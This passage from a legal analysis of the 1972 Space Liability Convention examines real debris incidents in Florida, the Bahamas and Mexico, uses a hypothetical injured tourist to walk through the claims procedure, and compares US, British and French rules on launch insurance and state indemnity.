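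Doubt about where debris came from also helps a company that everyone suspects. In November 2026, Mexico's environmental prosecutor, Profepa, complained about Starship debris on Playa Bagdad, a beach just south of the Texan border. SpaceX replied that its local partners had found very little there and that it was unclear whether even that came from its operations (Cruz, 2026, *SpaceX responde a Profepa por basura espacial hallada en Playa Bagdad*). The company has a point, because debris drifts. In the Bahamas, the government traced debris on other islands to three other launch companies, according to the Bahamian reporter Russell.

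The launching State is often best able to identify its own hardware, which gives it some control over the evidence. The Soviet Union did not exploit this in the Cosmos 954 case, but another government might.

### The house in Florida

On 8 March 2024 a piece of metal went through the roof of Alejandro and Cindy Otero's house in Naples, Florida, and then through an upstairs floor. Their son Daniel was in the next room. *A Defense Attorney's Guide to the Galaxy* (Worthy 2025), written by the family's lawyer, gives an unusually full account of what it took to get paid.

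The metal came from a 2.6-tonne pallet of used batteries that NASA controllers released from the International Space Station in March 2021. NASA said the pallet would burn up harmlessly, but a 1.6-pound support made of a heat-resistant alloy survived. Alejandro Otero left messages and sent emails but got no answer. NASA contacted the family only after a local television station reported the story. The family had its own experts examine and document the object before handing it over. NASA confirmed on 15 April that it was part of the pallet.

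The Oteros were Americans, and the Convention does not cover damage that a launching State does to its own nationals, as the space lawyer Christopher Johnson told Supercluster. A Mexican family would not have had to prove fault, but the United States could still have disputed the amount, as the Soviet Union presumably did with Canada. Supercluster's statement that the United States would have had to pay "without protest" if the house had been in Mexico or Canada is therefore too optimistic.

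NASA at first maintained that the family could claim only under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the law that allows people to sue the US government for negligence. Perry points out that this leaves Americans worse off than foreigners. It can even leave them worse off than Americans hurt by a private company's rocket, because some state laws may make the company strictly liable. The Act also bars claims over decisions that the law leaves to an agency's judgment. No statute or regulation specified how NASA should dispose of the pallet, so this defence might well have succeeded.

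Worthy first argued that the United States owed its own citizens what it had promised to foreigners, and asked the US government to take up the family's claim against any other country that NASA considered solely liable. The fallback was a negligence claim. American courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, as one did when an auxiliary fuel tank fell from a navy aircraft. That case helps the Oteros only a little, because a fuel tank should not fall off an aircraft, whereas NASA had dropped the pallet on purpose. The dispute would have been about whether NASA was careless to expect every piece to burn.

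The family had some evidence on that question. Six weeks before the release, NASA's inspector general had criticised the agency's debris models, though mainly for lacking the data needed to protect spacecraft. But Worthy concedes that it would have been very hard to find experts to testify that NASA had fallen below the accepted standard of care, since NASA arguably sets that standard.

NASA offered to settle on 22 November 2024, exactly six months after the family filed, and admitted no fault.

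| Claimant | Main losses claimed | Claimed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alejandro Otero | Insurance deductible, lost work, distress, experts and legal fees | $37,680.83 | $10,000.00 |
| Cindy Otero | Distress | $15,600.00 | $7,500.00 |
| Daniel Otero | Distress | $31,200.00 | $12,500.00 |
| The family's insurer | Repairs | $14,151.22 | $14,151.22 |
| Total | | $98,632.05 | $44,151.22 |

Cindy and Daniel together received $20,000 for distress alone. Florida law restricts such damages when nobody is physically hurt, and Worthy had expected them to be hard to recover in court. NASA therefore probably paid more than a judge would have ordered. Worthy thinks the agency was worried about how it would look to hold Americans to a harder test than foreigners. Worthy is not a neutral source, but the explanation is consistent with the figures. If it is right, the Convention helped the family even though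 it expressly excludes them.

The case also shows that a small claim can be expensive to pursue. The experts who examined the object charged $5,791.83, more than a third of the total repair bill of $16,651.22, and the law firm asked for a nominal $2,500. The Oteros estimated that they had spent 53 hours dealing with the accident. The money arrived in 2025 after months of delay, and only after Worthy asked NASA's inspector general to look into the matter.

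The exclusion also affects people who are not American. In 2002 a ten-kilogram block of aluminium from a Chinese satellite launch hit a six-year-old boy in China and broke his toe. He could not benefit from the treaty either, because his own country was the launching State.

A farmer in Minnesota may be in a better position. In October 2026 somebody found a metal dome 11 feet across in a cornfield there, and the suspected source is the upper stage of a Zhuque-2E, a rocket built by a private Chinese company. A few days later, plantation workers in Kalimantan, Indonesia, found a large sheet of charred metal after another Zhuque-2E stage had re-entered over the region. If the identifications are correct, China is a launching State in both cases, and the United States and Indonesia can claim for any crops the debris destroyed without proving that anyone was careless. They have until at least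 October 2027 to file. Because the rocket was foreign, the Minnesota farmer would then have the right that NASA denied to the Oteros.

### When the company pays for the clean-up

Another Starship broke up on 6 March 2025, about nine and a half minutes after launch, and hundreds of pieces washed ashore in the Bahamas. SpaceX had a recovery team in the country the next day. It promised to pay for removing the debris and for the environmental assessments (Eyewitness News, *Debris from SpaceX Starship Found in The Bahamas*). Its crews searched the seabed around Ragged Island with sonar and hauled the wreckage onto a company ship (Roulette, Reuters, 2025, *How SpaceX's rocket diplomacy backfired in the Bahamas*).

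The Bahamian government told the public that the 1972 Convention required SpaceX to pay for environmental remediation, ZNS Bahamas reported. That misstates the law. The Convention binds states, so any treaty claim would have been against the United States, and it does not clearly cover environmental harm. The Bahamas also appears never to have joined it.

In February 2024 the Bahamian government agreed to let SpaceX land its smaller Falcon 9 boosters in the country's territory for $100,000 each, which would allow the company to launch heavier payloads. By April 2025 that agreement was on hold, so SpaceX had a strong commercial reason to clean up quickly, whether or not anyone owed the Bahamas compensation under a treaty. The total cost of the cleanup is not public, and company officials could not confirm how much they had spent when Russell's newspaper asked.

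Officials in the Turks and Caicos met SpaceX on 25 January 2025, nine days after the explosion there, to draw up a recovery plan. Britain's air accident investigators also took part, according to the Turks and Caicos Islands Government's *SpaceX Incident Public Advisory #4* (2025). A treaty claim would probably have taken much longer.

Direct payment has drawbacks for the victims. The company can decide which losses to accept, and the public may never learn what it paid. When a company organises a beach clean-up, there is also no ruling that another island could rely on after the next explosion.

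### Asking for safer launches instead of money

In May 2025, the British minister Stephen Doughty wrote to the US State Department about the next Starship flight. According to ProPublica, which obtained the letter, he asked the United States to consider a different launch site or trajectory or, if that was impossible, a change in timing. He also asked for details of new safety measures and enough notice to warn residents. ProPublica reports no demand for compensation.

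The FAA had just raised the number of Starship launches allowed each year from five to 25. Within hours of ProPublica's report, it approved the next flight on the condition that the investigation into the previous explosion was completed first. It also expanded the area closed to aircraft and scheduled the launch outside the busiest travel times. The airport on the main island would have to close during the launch window.

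Compensation for one damaged car would not have reduced the risk from the next rocket. The Convention provides for payment after an accident, but it has no procedure for a neighbouring country to have a launch moved or stopped. A government worried about the next 25 flights therefore has good reason to use its influence on those flights rather than on a claim.

### Mexico's unfinished dispute

Mexico has come closest to a treaty claim. SpaceX's launch site, Starbase, is about two miles north of the border, and a Mexican environmental group had been documenting debris on nearby beaches since November 2024. In June 2025 a Starship blew up on a test stand and scattered debris over beaches in Tamaulipas state. President Claudia Sheinbaum said that if SpaceX had broken international law, "we will file any necessary claims", as Romero reported for the New York Times. SpaceX responded that its teams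 had been hindered from recovering debris in Mexico.

Sheinbaum set a stricter test for a Mexican claim than the Convention does. Mexico can claim for damage from a launch without showing that SpaceX or the United States broke any law.

That explosion, however, was an awkward basis for a claim because SpaceX was fuelling the rocket for an engine test on the ground. The Convention covers attempted launches, but SpaceX was not attempting one that day, so the United States could have argued that the treaty did not apply. A claim for debris from Starship's flights would not have this problem.

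Mexico instead used its own laws. It penalised SpaceX for unauthorised activities (Mexico Business News, *Mexico Sanctions SpaceX for Unauthorized Activities*) and removed a platform from the Gulf (IntelliNews, *Mexico removes SpaceX platform from Gulf after unauthorised operations*). Sheinbaum said in 2025 that several ministries had nearly finished a study of the damage. The study was still unpublished in late November 2026, according to the small news site YAC News (*Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast*, 2026).

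On 28 July 2026, Sheinbaum ruled out legal action for the time being and said she preferred to coordinate with SpaceX and the US government (Tribuna, *Sheinbaum descarta, por ahora, acciones legales contra SpaceX por residuos de cohete*, 2026). She said coordination had worked so far but did not rule out a later lawsuit (Corona, *Lanzamiento de Space X*, 2026). By then, more than a year had passed since the test-stand explosion, so Mexico had probably lost any treaty claim for that debris unless it had filed privately. A study still in progress would not have extended the deadline.

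The dispute resumed after a Starship booster came down in the Gulf on 13 November 2026. Two weeks later, Profepa confirmed that SpaceX debris was on the seabed off Playa Bagdad and said Mexican law required the company to remove it (Méndez, *Confirma Profepa que existe basura espacial de SpaceX en fondo marino*, 2026). Sheinbaum sought a meeting with American aviation authorities about SpaceX's use of Mexican airspace (Reuters, *Mexico seeking talks with U.S. on SpaceX airspace use*, 2026). On 3 December she said that Mexico had proposed relocating the launches and was still investigating the environmental damage (Tribuna, *México pide a Estados Unidos acuerdo sobre espacio aéreo, aclara Sheinbaum*, 2026).

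Researchers at Mexico's Universidad Iberoamericana want the government to go further. One of them, Raúl Gutiérrez Patiño, argues in Cuarto Poder's *Buscan exigir a EUA reparar daños por basura espacial* that Mexico can use the Convention, and if necessary its Claims Commission, because the launching State is responsible for private companies. He is right that the United States would be responsible, but what it would owe is less certain. The roughly two tonnes of recovered scrap prove that debris arrived, but not that it damaged anyone's property. Mexico's best claim would probably be for the cost of cleaning its beaches and seabed. Canada made a similar claim in 1979, but it had radioactive contamination to show that the land had become unusable. Claiming for any harm to the sea turtles that nest at Playa Bagdad would be harder still, since the Convention does not mention wildlife.

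A formal claim would also mean accusing the American government, not only SpaceX, and Mexico depends on the United States for trade and much else. Sheinbaum has not given this as a reason for not filing one, but it is a reasonable inference, because she has repeatedly threatened SpaceX with legal action while asking Washington for talks. A claim for beach cleaning might bring in a modest sum but make it harder to get the launches moved, and moving them would be worth far more to Mexico.

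### Does the treaty work without anyone using it?

The lack of claims could be a sign that the Convention is working. If everyone knows that a launching State must pay for damage on the ground, its companies may settle before the victim's government needs to present a claim. Motorists settle most minor accidents out of court for much the same reason.

The Bahamas case fits this explanation best. SpaceX arrived within a day and agreed to pay for everything, and the government publicly cited the treaty. The quick recovery plan in the Turks and Caicos also fits. The Florida settlement gives some indirect support, since Worthy used the treaty's standard to embarrass NASA into paying.

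But the Florida case also weakens the argument. NASA paid although the Convention gave the Oteros no rights, which shows that concern for its reputation can be enough to make an agency settle. SpaceX also had a reputation to protect in the Bahamas, as well as a valuable landing agreement, so it might have paid for the same clean-up without the treaty. An internal memo or an insurer's file showing that the company paid because the United States would otherwise be liable would be much better evidence, but none is public.

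The alternative explanation is that the treaty is too cumbersome for ordinary harm. The Skylab and damaged car cases support this directly, because the losses were too small to justify a claim between governments. The Kenya case supports it for a different reason: the country where the ring landed bears the cost of tracing it to a rocket. If Côte d'Ivoire was outside the treaty, its case supports neither explanation.

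Mexico is the most difficult case for the view that the treaty has an effect even when nobody makes a claim under it. The launching State is obvious, both countries are parties, and debris has been arriving for two years, yet there is no public sign of compensation. The treaty's rule is clear about fault but not about clean-up costs, so SpaceX and Washington have no settled obligation to pay them. A defender of the treaty could use this to explain the lack of compensation, but it is a large gap, because most falling debris leaves a mess and injures nobody.

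The second explanation therefore accounts for more of these cases. The treaty might still work after a serious accident, but none of the seven falls was nearly serious enough to test this. If a Starship had killed ten people in the Turks and Caicos, Britain would have had strong reason to claim, and the United States could not have defended itself by saying that SpaceX had been careful.

Small claims need a cheaper process than diplomacy. Worthy notes that the United States has no agency where people can report debris claims, while SpaceX's hotline exists to recover its hardware. A launching State could open an office that pays foreign victims up to, say, $100,000 if they prove where the debris came from and what the repair cost. The owner of the car in the Turks and Caicos could then have sent in a photograph and a garage bill, without needing a British minister to take up the claim.

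## How a state brings a claim, and the commission that has never met

A small-claims office would have been enough for the owner of the damaged car, but someone with a life-changing injury would need the Convention's full procedure. Suppose Kari, a Norwegian welder who lives permanently in Ireland, is on holiday in Mexico when a tank from an American rocket falls through the roof of her guesthouse. She loses a leg and can no longer work, and her losses total $2 million. All four countries are parties to the Liability Convention, and the United States is clearly the launching State.

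### Three governments that could claim

Kari needs a government to present her claim, and Article VIII of the Liability Convention allows three states to do it. Norway may claim because she is its national. If Norway has not presented a claim, Mexico may, because the damage happened on its territory. Ireland, where she lives, may claim only if neither Norway nor Mexico has presented a claim or announced that it will.

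The order leaves gaps. The Convention does not specify how long Mexico should wait for Norway to decide, or whether a Mexican claim would prevent a later Norwegian one. Norway can also delay Ireland's claim just by announcing that it intends to file its own. If Norway does so in the tenth month and then does not file, Ireland may run out of time, because the one-year filing period continues to run.

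These rules are generous, since ordinary diplomatic protection is generally open only to the victim's state of nationality. Pedrazzi nevertheless expects the second and third chances to have little practical effect. That is probably right, because Mexico has little reason to strain its relations with the United States over a Norwegian tourist. It would be more likely to help if the same tank had killed six Mexicans, since adding Kari to that claim would cause little further strain.

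If all three governments do nothing, there is no treaty claim, however strong the evidence. Kari would have to rely on national courts or on whatever her own government chose to pay her.

A government presents its claim through diplomatic channels. If it has no diplomatic relations with the launching State, it can ask another country to present the claim, or go through the UN Secretary-General if both states are UN members. Two parties have made declarations that conflict with this rule. According to Overheid.nl, Türkiye declared in 2007 that it would apply the Convention only to parties with which it has diplomatic relations, and Kuwait declared in 1972 that it had no obligation to apply it to Israel. Türkiye has no diplomatic relations with Cyprus, so it might refuse to consider a claim for a Cypriot hurt by a Turkish rocket.

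### Why the order of claims and lawsuits matters

Norway can claim for Kari even if she has not gone to the American courts. Under ordinary diplomatic protection, she would usually have to try them first.

But while Kari is suing in an American court, no state may present a treaty claim for the same loss. Pedrazzi points out that this temporary bar will usually be permanent. A lawsuit is likely to last more than a year, so if Kari sued first and lost, Norway would probably have missed its one-year deadline. A victim who sees a lawyer before contacting the foreign ministry could lose the treaty claim without realising it.

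It is safer for the state to present its claim before the victim sues. Pedrazzi thinks she may still sue afterward, unless the law of the country where she sues prevents it. She should not expect to collect twice, because the Convention aims only to restore her to her position before the damage.

The bar applies only to the same damage, so if the guesthouse owner sued in Texas over the roof, Norway could still claim for Kari's leg. It also mentions only claims in the courts and agencies of a launching State and claims under other treaties. On that wording, a lawsuit against the rocket company in a Mexican court would not block Norway's claim.

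### How a Claims Commission would work

Suppose Norway files in time, but the two governments cannot negotiate a settlement. Either may demand a Claims Commission one year after Norway notifies the United States that it has submitted its documents. A claimant that is slow to send the hospital bills therefore delays its own right to a commission.

Each government then has two months to appoint a member, and together they choose a chairman. If they cannot agree on one within four months of the demand, either may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one within another two months. If the United States fails to appoint its member, Norway can ask the chairman to decide the case alone. A launching State therefore cannot prevent a commission from forming by refusing to take part.

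States on the same side of a claim jointly appoint one member. If debris from the 2009 satellite collision hurt people in Argentina, and Argentina claimed against both Russia and the United States, the two governments would have to agree on an appointee. That could be difficult, because each would want to blame the other for the crash. If they could not agree, the chairman would again decide the claim alone.

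The commission sets its own procedure and decides by majority vote. It determines whether the launching State owes compensation and how much, using the standard of full restoration in Article XII. It has a year to decide, which it can extend if necessary, and it must give reasons and publish the result. The two governments split the expenses equally unless the commission decides otherwise. The Convention gives Kari no role in this process, though the commission could choose to hear her.

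### Canada's claim on this timetable

Canada was both the state of nationality and the state where the damage occurred, so no other government had a competing right to claim. No commission has ever met, but the dates of Canada's claim give some idea of how long one might have taken. Pietkiewicz recounts that on 28 February 1978, five weeks after Cosmos 954 fell, Canada told the Soviet Union that it intended to claim its search and recovery costs.

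The table assumes that Canada demanded a commission as soon as it could. Each later step has two possible dates because Canada sent some of its documents only on 15 March 1979, about seven weeks after the claim. The Soviet Union could have argued that the documents were incomplete until then.

| Step | Time allowed | Canada's date |
|---|---|---|
| Present the claim | One year from the damage | 23 January 1979 (actual) |
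| Negotiate | One year from notice that the documents are in | Until 23 January or 15 March 1980 |
| Appoint one member each | Two months from the demand | By March or May 1980 |
| Agree on a chairman | Four months from the demand | By May or July 1980 |
| Have the Secretary-General choose one instead | Two more months | By July or September 1980 |
| Issue the award | One year from the commission's creation, unless extended | By July or September 1981 |

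Talks opened in February 1980, between the two dates on which Canada might have gained the right to demand a commission. The Soviet Union may have agreed to talk because it did not want three outsiders publishing their views on a secret military reactor. This is only an inference from the dates, and Moscow had already promised a response in September 1979, so it may just have been late.

Schwartz and Berlin overstated the pressure on Moscow when they wrote that Canada, by invoking the Convention, had obliged the Soviet Union to settle within a year or establish a commission. The duty to establish one arises only if either side asks for it, and neither did, so the two governments were free to keep talking until April 1981.

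Schwartz and Berlin also thought that the Convention's procedure was exclusive once a state had started it. In their view, Canada could not have taken the dispute to the International Court of Justice during the talks, or afterwards if a commission had rejected its claim.

Canada had little reason to give up on the talks for a commission. It settled less than four months before the earlier of the two deadlines for an award, so a commission might not have been any faster. Interest would not have made up for the delay, because in the Statement of Claim that JAXA reproduces, Canada reserved a right to interest only from the date of an award.

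### Ten states that accept binding awards

Moscow could also have rejected any award, because Article XIX makes an award only a recommendation unless both sides agree to be bound.

States can agree in advance by making a declaration, an option that comes from the resolution in which the General Assembly approved the Convention in November 1971. A United Nations report records that on 11 November Belgium introduced the wording on behalf of a group of 13 states. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 93 votes to none, with Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstaining. According to Schwartz and Berlin, Canada abstained because a person hurt by a foreign space object might receive less than the victim of a more ordinary accident.

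In July 2025, Overheid.nl listed ten states that had agreed to accept a claims commission's awards as binding: Greece and Ireland (1972), New Zealand (1974), Canada (1975), Sweden (1976), Denmark (1977), Austria (1980), the Netherlands (1981), Norway (1995) and Finland (2001). The United States, Russia, China, France, India and Japan were not on the list.

Nine of the ten made their promise only to states that accept the same obligation, so Canada's declaration was no help against the Soviet Union, which had not made one. New Zealand set no such condition, so a country that has promised nothing could probably hold New Zealand to an award by agreeing to be bound once a dispute arises.

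The Convention's 100 parties form 4,950 possible pairs of states. The declarations guarantee a binding award in advance for only 45 of those pairs, fewer than one in a hundred. They may cover an even smaller share of likely disputes, because most of the ten declaring states launch very little. Ireland's declaration, for example, guarantees it a binding award mainly against states whose launches are unlikely to cause it damage.

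In Kari's case, Norway has made a declaration and the United States has not, so the award would be a recommendation. If the tank had come from a rocket that New Zealand alone had launched, the award would be binding. The United States could still agree to a binding award after the accident, or make a declaration at any time. Finland made its declaration 24 years after joining the treaty.

### Would a government pay a recommended award?

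Pedrazzi considers the procedure for settling claims to be the Convention's main flaw. When its award is not binding, a commission is a form of *conciliation*, in which outsiders propose a settlement that either side may refuse. Pedrazzi adds that the process is close to arbitration because the commission applies international law and must publish its reasons.

Suppose a commission recommends $1.8 million for Kari. The United States would still have a binding duty to compensate her under Article II, but it could dispute the amount indefinitely, and the Convention provides no further way to make it pay.

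The best argument for this arrangement is that a government can pay a recommended sum while denying that it lost, much as the Soviet Union paid Canada without admitting liability. A government may also be more willing to cooperate with a commission whose decision it can refuse, especially if the accident involved a military satellite. Once the commission's reasons are public, the government may find it easier to pay $1.8 million than to explain its refusal to every other government.

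That pressure would probably be much weaker if the award were $4 billion, or if the claimant depended on the launching State for aid. Nobody knows how often governments would pay, because no commission has made an award. Even a binding award doesn't guarantee payment. Albania went more than forty years without paying the compensation that the International Court of Justice awarded Britain for warships damaged in the Corfu Channel.

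Still, binding awards would be better for victims, even in cases that settle. A launching State that can reject an award has less reason to offer the full amount during talks, since the worst it faces is a recommendation. This may be partly why Canada accepted half of what it had claimed.

### Whose claim is it?

Espousal gives Kari help that she could not easily buy. Norway has diplomats in Washington, experts who can examine the tank, and lawyers who will not charge her. An American official is also much more likely to answer a diplomatic note than an email from an injured tourist.

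But once Norway takes up the claim, Norway controls it. It could accept $600,000 to end the matter before a trade negotiation, or drop the claim, and nothing in the Convention requires it to ask Kari first. A state can even settle claims for injuries that nobody has suffered yet. If someone at Baker Lake had fallen ill from the radiation in 1985, Canada would already have given up the treaty claim for that illness in its 1981 settlement.

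Kari also has to get the money from Norway. On the traditional view of diplomatic protection, a state claims for an injury to itself, so the compensation belongs to the state. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, only recommended that states pass it on, after reasonable deductions. Pedrazzi argues that compensation under the Liability Convention is for the victim's own loss, so national law must ensure the victim receives it. This argument fits the Convention's aim of restoring the injured person, but the Convention has no express rule about handing over the money.

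Italy has dealt with part of the problem. Under a 1983 law that Pedrazzi describes, it compensates Italian victims of foreign space objects even if it made a claim and received nothing. It also pays them if it never made a claim, unless another state has obtained compensation for them. Foreign victims can collect from Italy only if it has obtained compensation from the launching state. If Kari were Italian, her income would not depend on whether her government was willing to bring a claim against the United States. If it was unwilling, taxpayers would bear the loss, which seems fairer than leaving it with her.

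### Suing the company instead

If Kari sues the rocket company, she decides whether to settle, and a court can enforce a judgment in her favour against the company's assets. She also has to find and pay her own lawyers and experts, at least until she wins.

The larger disadvantage is that the Convention's absolute liability binds the United States, not the company. Kari might therefore have to prove negligence, depending on which law applies. The court would first have to decide whether it could hear a case about a Norwegian injured in Mexico by an American rocket, and which country's law to use.

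She is therefore more likely to establish liability under the treaty, but more likely to collect compensation through a lawsuit. She should ask Norway to file first, and approach Mexico and Ireland if it hesitates. In Texas, for example, she would generally have two years to file a personal injury lawsuit, so she could wait until the treaty deadline had passed before suing there.

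## How national space laws pass the cost to companies

If the United States paid Norway $2 million for Kari's leg, American taxpayers would probably not bear the cost. The Liability Convention leaves a launching state free to recover the money from the company. The United States, Britain and France recover the first part of it through licensing. A company needs a licence to launch, and to get one it normally has to buy insurance that covers the government as well as itself. A state may also have a right of *recourse*, which lets it claim back from the company what it paid to another state.

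None of the three always requires the company to pay without limit. They differ in how much the company must pay and in who pays above that amount.

### The United States: insurance, then Congress, then the company

For each launch or re-entry it licenses, the FAA estimates the *maximum probable loss*, the largest loss it can reasonably expect. eCFR's *Financial Responsibility*, the government's online text of the rules in force in July 2026, requires the FAA to count any loss from harm to outsiders that has at least a one-in-ten-million chance of happening. If the FAA's analysts estimated a one-in-two-million chance of an $80 million accident and a one-in-fifty-million chance of a $300 million accident, the company would have to insure for at least $80 million but less than $300 million.

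The company needs at most $500 million of this insurance, or less if the world's insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable price. The policy must pay from the first dollar and cover the government, the customer and the contractors. A missed premium or a breach by the launch company does not end the government's cover.

Kari's claim would fall well within such a policy. If she sued the company instead, she would have to do so in federal court, under a provision in govinfo's *Acquiring United States Government property and services*. The launch insurance statute, printed in the same document, requires the companies involved in a launch to waive claims against each other, so each bears its own losses.

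The federal government promises to pay claims above the insurance, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches*, a report by Congress's audit office, put this limit at about $2.7 billion in 2012. After further inflation, it is roughly $4 billion in 2026. The $500 million ceiling on insurance, which dates from 1988, is not adjusted for inflation and is now worth little more than a third of its original value.

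The government's promise to pay claims above a company's insurance depends on Congress. The current statute, in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, allows payment only if Congress has already provided the money or passes a law to provide it. Once a court decision indicates that claims may exceed the insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The Senate must then consider the plan within 60 days of session, with debate limited to ten hours. A plan for a single accident may not exceed $1.5 billion, and the statute doesn't mention adjusting this limit for inflation, although the promised amount rises with prices. Congress might therefore need to pass an ordinary law to cover any promised amount above the limit.

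The government will not pay for harm caused by the licensee's wilful misconduct. It must also have a chance to join the defence, and eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* requires the FAA to approve any settlement that uses federal money.

The promise covers licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028. SpaceNews reported that a defence bill moved the deadline from September 2025. Congress has extended the promise nine times since 1999.

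The usual account is that the company is liable for anything above the federal layer, but the regulation is less clear. Under it, the licensee remains ultimately responsible for losses that the United States suffers, except to the extent that "the licensee has no liability" for claims above that level. The better reading is that this exception protects a company only if another rule has already freed it from liability, because the statute caps the government's promise to pay but not the company's liability. A company could still read the exception as a release from all claims above the federal layer.

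Companies also generally need launch insurance only until 30 days after the satellite separates from the rocket. If a spent stage from a licensed launch falls on a foreign village four months later, the policy may have expired, and the federal promise to pay then applies from the first dollar. The rules do not require insurance for a satellite's years in orbit, so the government could not count on a launch policy to pay for a satellite that came down nine years later.

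### The United Kingdom: a small bill for the company and no limit for the state

In Britain, section 36 of the *Space Industry Act 2018* requires anyone carrying out spaceflight activities to indemnify the government against claims arising from them. The Department for Transport's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) cite the Liability Convention as one possible source of such claims.

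The 2018 Act allowed the regulator to limit this indemnity but did not require it to. Supporters of a change argued that the risk of unlimited liability kept investors away. Westminster Brief's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Bill* reports that one supporter asked in the debate what would happen if a claim exceeded the insurance a company could sensibly buy. The UK Parliament's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025* (2025) changed "may" to "must" in the 2018 Act and took effect on 18 February 2026.

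The change made little immediate difference. European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight* reports that all three launch licences issued by then already had a limit. Virgin Orbit's 2022 licence had a limit of $250 million. Skyrora and Rocket Factory Augsburg received limits of £10.5 million in 2025.

Rocket Factory Augsburg is a German company, but it must indemnify Britain because it plans to launch from Shetland. Its licence, the Civil Aviation Authority's *Spaceflight Operator Licence for Launch of RFA ONE* (2025), requires insurance for the same £10.5 million. The policy must also cover the governments of the customers who procure the launch, unless the parties agree otherwise. This precaution is sensible given the disagreement over whether a customer's home state is a launching State.

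The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on insurance requirements and liabilities under the Space Industry Act 2018* (2025) explains how the regulator sets the amount for a launch. The regulator models possible accidents and applies standard values, including £221,000 for a death, £199,000 for an injury and £1,843 for each square metre of a damaged building. At those values, an accident that killed ten people, injured twenty, destroyed a 2,000-square-metre warehouse and ruined ten hectares of crops would cost about £10.3 million, just within the limit. That total includes a fixed £250,000 for environmental damage, such as the cost of a public clean-up.

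Canada's 1979 claim for cleaning up after Cosmos 954 would be about C$25 million at today's prices, which is more than the £10.5 million limit. The comparison shows how low the limit is, although a reactor satellite is much dirtier than a small rocket.

The British government pays claims above the limit, with no cap. The company loses the limit's protection if it was grossly negligent, committed wilful misconduct, or caused the damage by breaking its licence conditions or the law. This is stricter than the American rule, under which only wilful misconduct ends the federal government's promise to pay.

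British law also fixes a problem that the Otero family faced in Florida. According to the guidance, people in the United Kingdom can claim from the operator without proving fault, so that they have the same rights as foreigners under the Convention. In exchange, they can't sue a company that follows the rules just because its launches are a nuisance.

The British system still applies once a satellite is in orbit, unlike the American insurance rules. Until recently, an operator's liability for a standard satellite mission was limited to €60 million. For applications received after 1 December 2026, the limit will be £50 million, £20 million or zero, according to the outcome published with the UK Space Agency's *Consultation on Orbital Liabilities, Insurance, Charging and Space Sustainability* (2023). An operator starts at £50 million and can seek a reduction. The first criteria are whether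 it has completed the agency's security assessments and how it learns about keeping space usable.

### France: the operator answers first

France passed its first general space law, the Space Operations Act, in 2008, after almost three decades of launching commercial satellites. The act makes the operator alone liable to outsiders, so a victim does not have to work out whether the rocket company or one of its suppliers made the mistake. It applies the treaty's split between absolute and fault liability to the operator.

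If France has paid another state under the Liability Convention, it can recover the money from the operator, but only up to a ceiling set in the operator's authorisation. If victims sue the operator directly and win more than the ceiling, France guarantees the excess, provided the operation took place from France or another country in the European Economic Area. The operator loses both protections if it caused the damage deliberately.

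A French finance law of 2008 set the ceiling at between €50 million and €70 million, and €60 million became the usual figure for launches from Kourou. The operator must have insurance or another financial guarantee.

French law also ends the operator's liability once it has met all the obligations in its authorisation, or at the latest one year after it should have met them. The state then becomes liable instead. In Britain, an operator that leaves a satellite in orbit must go on indemnifying the government even after it no longer needs insurance. The British rule is better for taxpayers if the company still exists, but if it has gone bankrupt, both governments are in the same position.

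### What the EU Space Act would leave alone

The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025. It would set common rules on avoiding collisions, disposing of satellites, protecting them from cyberattack and measuring their environmental effects. The rules would also apply to foreign companies that sell space services in the European Union. The proposed starting date is 2030, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments must first agree to the act.

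The proposal does not harmonise liability to victims, insurance or state guarantees. A company could therefore meet the same safety rules everywhere in the Union but face a different limit on what it must pay in each country. It would still have a reason to choose the state where it would pay the least, much as Kerrest feared with launches at sea.

The act could nevertheless help a state that claims under the Liability Convention after a collision in orbit. A binding European rule on when to move a satellite would give that state a specific standard to cite as evidence of fault.

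### A launch that does $5 billion of damage

Suppose a rocket crashes into a foreign port and does $5 billion of damage. The port's government claims the full amount under the Liability Convention, and the launching State pays. Nobody was grossly negligent or acted deliberately, and no other launching State contributes.

The table shows who would have ended up paying if the launch had been American, British or French. It assumes that the FAA required the maximum $500 million of insurance, that Congress honoured the federal promise in full, and that the limit was £10.5 million for the British company and €60 million for the French one. Pounds are converted at $1.35 and euros at $1.15.

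| Who pays | United States | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's insurer | $500 million | $14 million | $69 million |
| The state | About $4 billion | $4.986 billion | $4.931 billion |
| The company, above the state's layer | About $500 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Taxpayers' share | About 80% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

The foreign port should receive the same $5 billion in each case. National law determines only how the launching State and its company split the cost. If Congress refused to approve a compensation plan, the United States would still owe the money under the treaty.

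Congress's decision would matter far more if the port's owners sued the company in an American court. The federal promise covers successful claims against the company, so unless Congress voted to pay, the company would owe everything above its insurance. Few launch companies could pay $4.5 billion, so the owners' government would do better to use the treaty.

Taxpayers would also have to cover the American company's last $500 million if it went bankrupt. A lower insurance requirement would increase that exposure. If the company carried only $100 million of insurance, the federal layer would end at about $4.1 billion, and the company's own share would rise to $900 million.

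A grossly negligent British company would lose its liability limit and owe the government the full $5 billion. But its insurance would still cover only £10.5 million, and a start-up could pay little more before it failed. The French and American companies would keep their protection, because gross negligence is not deliberate wrongdoing.

The laws differ more for smaller accidents, which are more likely. If the damage were $50 million, the French company or its insurer would pay all of it. The American insurer would also pay all of it if the FAA had required at least that much coverage. British taxpayers would pay about $36 million of it.

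### Did the treaty make governments inspect rockets?

Supporters of state liability argue that governments will take more care to prevent accidents if they have to pay for them. There is good evidence that the treaty led governments to protect their budgets. The Department for Transport says openly that the British indemnity exists to offset claims against the state. All three countries also use insurance to cover the first part of the cost.

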